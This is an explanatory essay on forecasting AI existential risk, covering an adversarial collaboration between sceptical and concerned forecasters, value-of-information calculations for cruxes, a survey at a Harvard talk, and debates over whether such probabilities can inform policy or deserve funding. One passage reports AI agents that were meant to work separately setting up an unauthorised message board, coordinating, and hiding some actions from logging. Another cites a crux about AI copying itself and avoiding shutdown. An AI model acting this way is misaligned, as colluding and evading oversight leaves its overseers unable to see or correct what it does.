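| The same, final answer | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI outdoes humans mentally in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
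| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the medians for existential catastrophe shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The discussion shouldn't get credit for all of that change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. They might have made the same change without meeting a sceptic. The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news but didn't take part.

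The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The organisers had first wanted to include the loss of humanity's long-term potential, but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether a permanent dystopia had occurred. The definition therefore excluded most versions of gradual disempowerment and permanent dictatorship, so participants who agreed about those theories couldn't show it in their main forecasts.

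The two groups came much closer on the question about the next 1,000 years, with totals of 30% and 40%. The question covered extinction that AI caused on purpose, by accident or through misuse; misalignment that halved the population; and human well-being that fell below 4 on a ten-point scale because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The similar totals suggest that much of the dispute was about when AI would do severe harm, and the timing of the forecasts supports this. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the 1,000 years, so the groups still disagreed about this century even when milder disasters were included.

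Both groups thought AI would almost certainly surpass humans at most mental work this century, but their median dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Some sceptics argued that physical abilities would matter too and a long tail of tasks would still need people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

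### Measuring a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to name events that would change their estimates. Most of these events could be checked by 2030. They measured each event's value of information, which is how much a person's belief would change on average if they learned whether the event had happened. The measure has to count the size of a change and ignore its direction, because a coherent person who expected to become more worried should already be more worried, so the possible increases and decreases average to zero.

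In one of their examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. Her estimate would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are coherent, since 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 is 25. To turn them into a single value, one can use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is greatest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%:

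H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The event's value is her uncertainty now minus the uncertainty she expects to have after learning the answer:

H(0.25) − [0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297)] ≈ 0.811 − 0.769 = 0.042

An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 of her uncertainty, so the event is about 5% as informative as the oracle. In the matching example, a sceptic at 1% gives an event a 20% chance and would move to 3.37% if it happened or 0.41% if it didn't. That event is about 9% as informative as an oracle. Both results fit Rosenberg and colleagues' summary that at least half of each group had a question at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle.

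The researchers also measured how each answer could be expected to change the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant, because a question can be informative for both people without bringing them closer together. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, this question was expected to reduce the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.48.

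A hypothetical example helps explain why the figure was so low. Two experts, one who puts the risk at 25% and one who puts it at 1%, consider an event of this kind.

| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned expert | 60% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |

Their gap is 24 points now. It would be 29.5 points if the event happened and 9.5 if it didn't. If we give the event a 35% chance, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 16.5 points, almost a third smaller than before. But suppose the sceptic also thought the event 60% likely, and would move to 1.5% if it happened and 0.25% if it didn't. The gap would then be 33.5 or 9.75 points, and the expected gap would be:

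0.6 × 33.5 + 0.4 × 9.75 = 24

If two people give an event the same probability, they can't expect learning the outcome to bring them closer on average, even if the event matters to both. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future while disagreeing about extinction. If the groups in 2023 were similar, near-term events could hardly have closed much of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

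Several questions together might do more than any one alone, but the researchers didn't know how the answers were related. They therefore couldn't say how participants would react if, for instance, METR found dangerous abilities and AI systems had also begun to cause large-scale harm.

Researchers can also test participants' predictions about what would change their minds. Sceptics were usually unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take a test separately set up an unauthorised message board, coordinated their work, and found ways to keep OpenAI from logging some of their actions. This is close enough to copying themselves or avoiding shutdown to make a second interview worthwhile, though it isn't the same. If the sceptics' estimates have hardly changed, either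 they don't regard this as the kind of evidence they meant, or people are poor judges of what would persuade them, which would make a list of cruxes less useful than it looks.

### Waiting for other people to change their minds

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. They also acknowledge that people may simply follow their social or intellectual circle.

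A crux that depends on a colleague changing their mind is awkward to act on. If ten experts are each waiting for the other nine to change their minds, all ten may keep a view that none of them would defend on the evidence alone. And if one well-known expert changes their mind for a bad reason, the others may follow. An organiser can learn more by asking what the participant thinks would change the colleague's mind. The answer might identify an event, such as an experiment with a clear result, that both could look out for now.

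The project hardly examined rival theories. The institute notes that people within each group disagreed about which dangers were the most likely, and it left for future work whether different "stories" of how AI goes wrong affect the forecasts. The questions each group preferred only hint at the theories behind their forecasts. Concerned participants mostly chose questions about alignment research, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. But a sceptic who chose a question about lethal technologies could have had war, misuse or takeover in mind.

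Ranking questions by their bearing on extinction can also give a low rank to those that distinguish between theories. Suppose an expert puts P(doom) at 10% whether or not a certain event happens, and now thinks takeover and war are equally likely to be the cause. She gives the event a 50% chance. If it happens, her probability that a catastrophe would be caused by takeover will rise to 80%, and if it doesn't, that probability will fall to 20%. A question about this event has no value of information about whether a catastrophe will happen, so the 2023 method would have ranked it last. Yet the answer would remove 28% of her uncertainty about the cause, which she needs to know if she is choosing between alignment research and arms control.

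### Understanding a disagreement without reducing it

The collaboration is stronger evidence that exercises help people understand a disagreement than that they reduce it. Participants summarised the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, which the researchers count as moderate evidence that the dispute does not rest on misunderstanding. The researchers also traced the dispute to some general assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

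Readers of the institute's summary questioned parts of this account. One pointed out that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to avoid extinction, and that the sceptics' summary of that position omitted it. Soares made the same point against Carlsmith's list of premises. It can change an estimate a great deal, so the sceptics' understanding had at least one important gap. Another reader doubted that the two groups differed generally in how much they trusted long arguments, because the project didn't check whether the concerned group trusted such arguments on other subjects. A third suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, whereas a sceptic can point to the historical record. If that is right, the two groups might swap styles of argument in a debate where the sceptics were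 predicting something new.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to produce similar results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of surveyed scholars who had taken part in one said it had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories, but they often came away with a better idea of when each one holds. One said that the joint studies showed when their collaborator's intuition was correct and when their own was. People who disagree about the cause of a future AI catastrophe may learn less from working together, because they can't run an experiment, as those scholars usually could.

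Understanding a disagreement better is useful even when nobody changes their mind. A funder that learns its two advisers disagree about whether society would react in time can pay for research on how governments have responded to past warnings. Knowing only that one adviser's P(doom) is 20% and the other's is 0.12% would not help it choose what to fund. But no study has yet shown that dividing probability among theories improves a discussion more than an ordinary conversation of the same length. To test this, an organiser could randomly assign pairs of experts to compare either their single P(doom) figures or their probabilities for several theories. Each expert would then write a summary of the other's view, and the other would grade it.

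### A lecture at Harvard

Exercises can also record changes of mind as they happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did this at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument from his book with Yudkowsky that advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

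Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) kept the same range, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

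| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person, who had heard nothing at all about the arguments before, is not in the table.)

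The experts' 20% is only two people, both of whom moved down. If moves up and down were equally likely, this would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so it is very weak evidence of a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. The experts may also have heard all of Soares's arguments before, so that only the rest of the conversation could surprise them.

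The difference between newcomers and experienced people is better supported. Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how much they had heard about the subject. After an hour of discussion, those who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of real learning, but a one-sided speech that taught people nothing true could have the same effect.

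The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. No similar group heard a sceptic. The survey also asked for only one overall probability, so it can't show whether listeners adopted Soares's theory of takeover or merely became more worried about AI. A study of rival theories could ask the audience to divide 100% among the causes before and after hearing an advocate for each, and vary the order of the speakers between events.

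### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard such figures. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because they know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency and can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. No comparable theory exists for technology and government. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

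They then argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether he or she exaggerates very small risks. A forecaster who always gives the true probability is better than one who does the same but never goes below 1%. But the two differ only on rare events, so their scores barely differ. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead, you would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion with the Brier score.

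This last argument, which concerns tiny probabilities, is weak against conditional probabilities such as the share of AI catastrophes that war would cause. If an expert put that share at 40% and it was really 10%, a modest number of outcomes would soon reveal the error. But there are no outcomes yet, and the other two objections apply in full, because nobody can count past AI catastrophes by cause or derive the shares from an accepted theory.

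Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can legitimately restrict what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, only if it gives them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that an unexplained guess doesn't meet this standard. They don't object to forecasting as research. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons, and say policymakers should ignore surveys that present only pooled numbers. The 2020 survey of theories is close to being such a survey, since it published averages and measures of spread but few reasons.

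A common reply is that officials can't avoid judging the risk, because doing nothing means acting as if it were small. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast without a reference class. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay objected that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, and asked whether the policies shouldn't work in that case too.

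A Metaculus employee argued that numerical probabilities are clearer than words such as "negligible" and make it possible to follow opinion over time. Forecasters on the platform put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. During that period, some newspaper pieces confidently claimed that Russia would invade and others that it wouldn't. The example supports forecasting, but it doesn't answer the objection about unique events, because invasions have precedents and forecasters soon learn the result.

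The same defence included an invented person who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of a severe AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are incoherent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. The mistake gives some support to both sides. Even people who work with probabilities can write down inconsistent ones, but nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only that the risk was tiny and that a cyberattack would be worrying.

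### False precision and anchors

Numbers can look more exact than the opinions behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the United States Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. If a reader can find 15% reassuring, the figure alone conveys little.

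Rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% removes some of the false precision without losing anything important. In a debate about forecasting on the EA Forum, one participant knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. CSET's brief on Belief and Plausibility recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These steps don't make the underlying opinion more accurate, but they make its uncertainty harder for readers to overlook.

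Published figures may also become anchors. Narayanan and Kapoor particularly worry about reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's median. Once the 2022 tournament's medians were public, participants in a later tournament could score well by adjusting those medians slightly. Estimates would then converge without new evidence. A forecaster who had put extinction at 22% during the tournament said that seeing its results hardly changed his prediction, but he had already shown he was willing to disagree with most other forecasters.

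The worry that readers will copy the first published estimates is stronger for individual theories than for a single P(doom), because few other figures have been published for them. An organiser could publish the arguments for each theory with the full range of answers and leave out the average. Answers for war, for example, ran from almost nothing to over 70%, a range that gives readers no obvious number to copy.

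### The 2026 dispute over funding

Even an exercise that improves discussion may not be worth the time and money. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, estimated that people had put thousands of working years into forecasting, and complained that it still received tens of millions of dollars a year. He thought that the early grants could be justified by the approach some philanthropists take, which accepts many failures in the hope of a few very large successes, but that funders who reason this way have to stop when the successes don't come. In his view, funders kept giving because forecasting had become part of the culture of effective altruism. Coefficient Giving had recently closed its forecasting fund, but he expected it to keep making such grants through other programmes.

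The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior American security officials. He said confidentiality prevented him from giving many details, which leaves outsiders unable to assess these claims fully. One critic suggested that the institute estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its work had made the change. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Abramovitch's post offered a public example. In 2016 several prominent media outlets gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning the American presidential election, and the commenter credited prediction markets with making such overconfident figures rarer since.

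Most of this dispute was about forecasting platforms, tournaments and markets. Surveys about theories of AI catastrophe are much smaller, so the dispute doesn't settle whether to fund them. The 2020 survey needed only one questionnaire and 75 respondents, whereas the adversarial collaboration took its 22 participants about 1,200 hours in total, if the median hours were typical. The collaboration produced a list of cruxes and a clearer account of why the two sides disagree.

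The chief executive also conceded that forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research, ideally by several experts who disagree. For theories of catastrophe, that would mean commissioning a careful written case for each theory before asking anyone for probabilities. These would take far longer to produce than the survey, but they would remain useful to readers who distrust the numbers.
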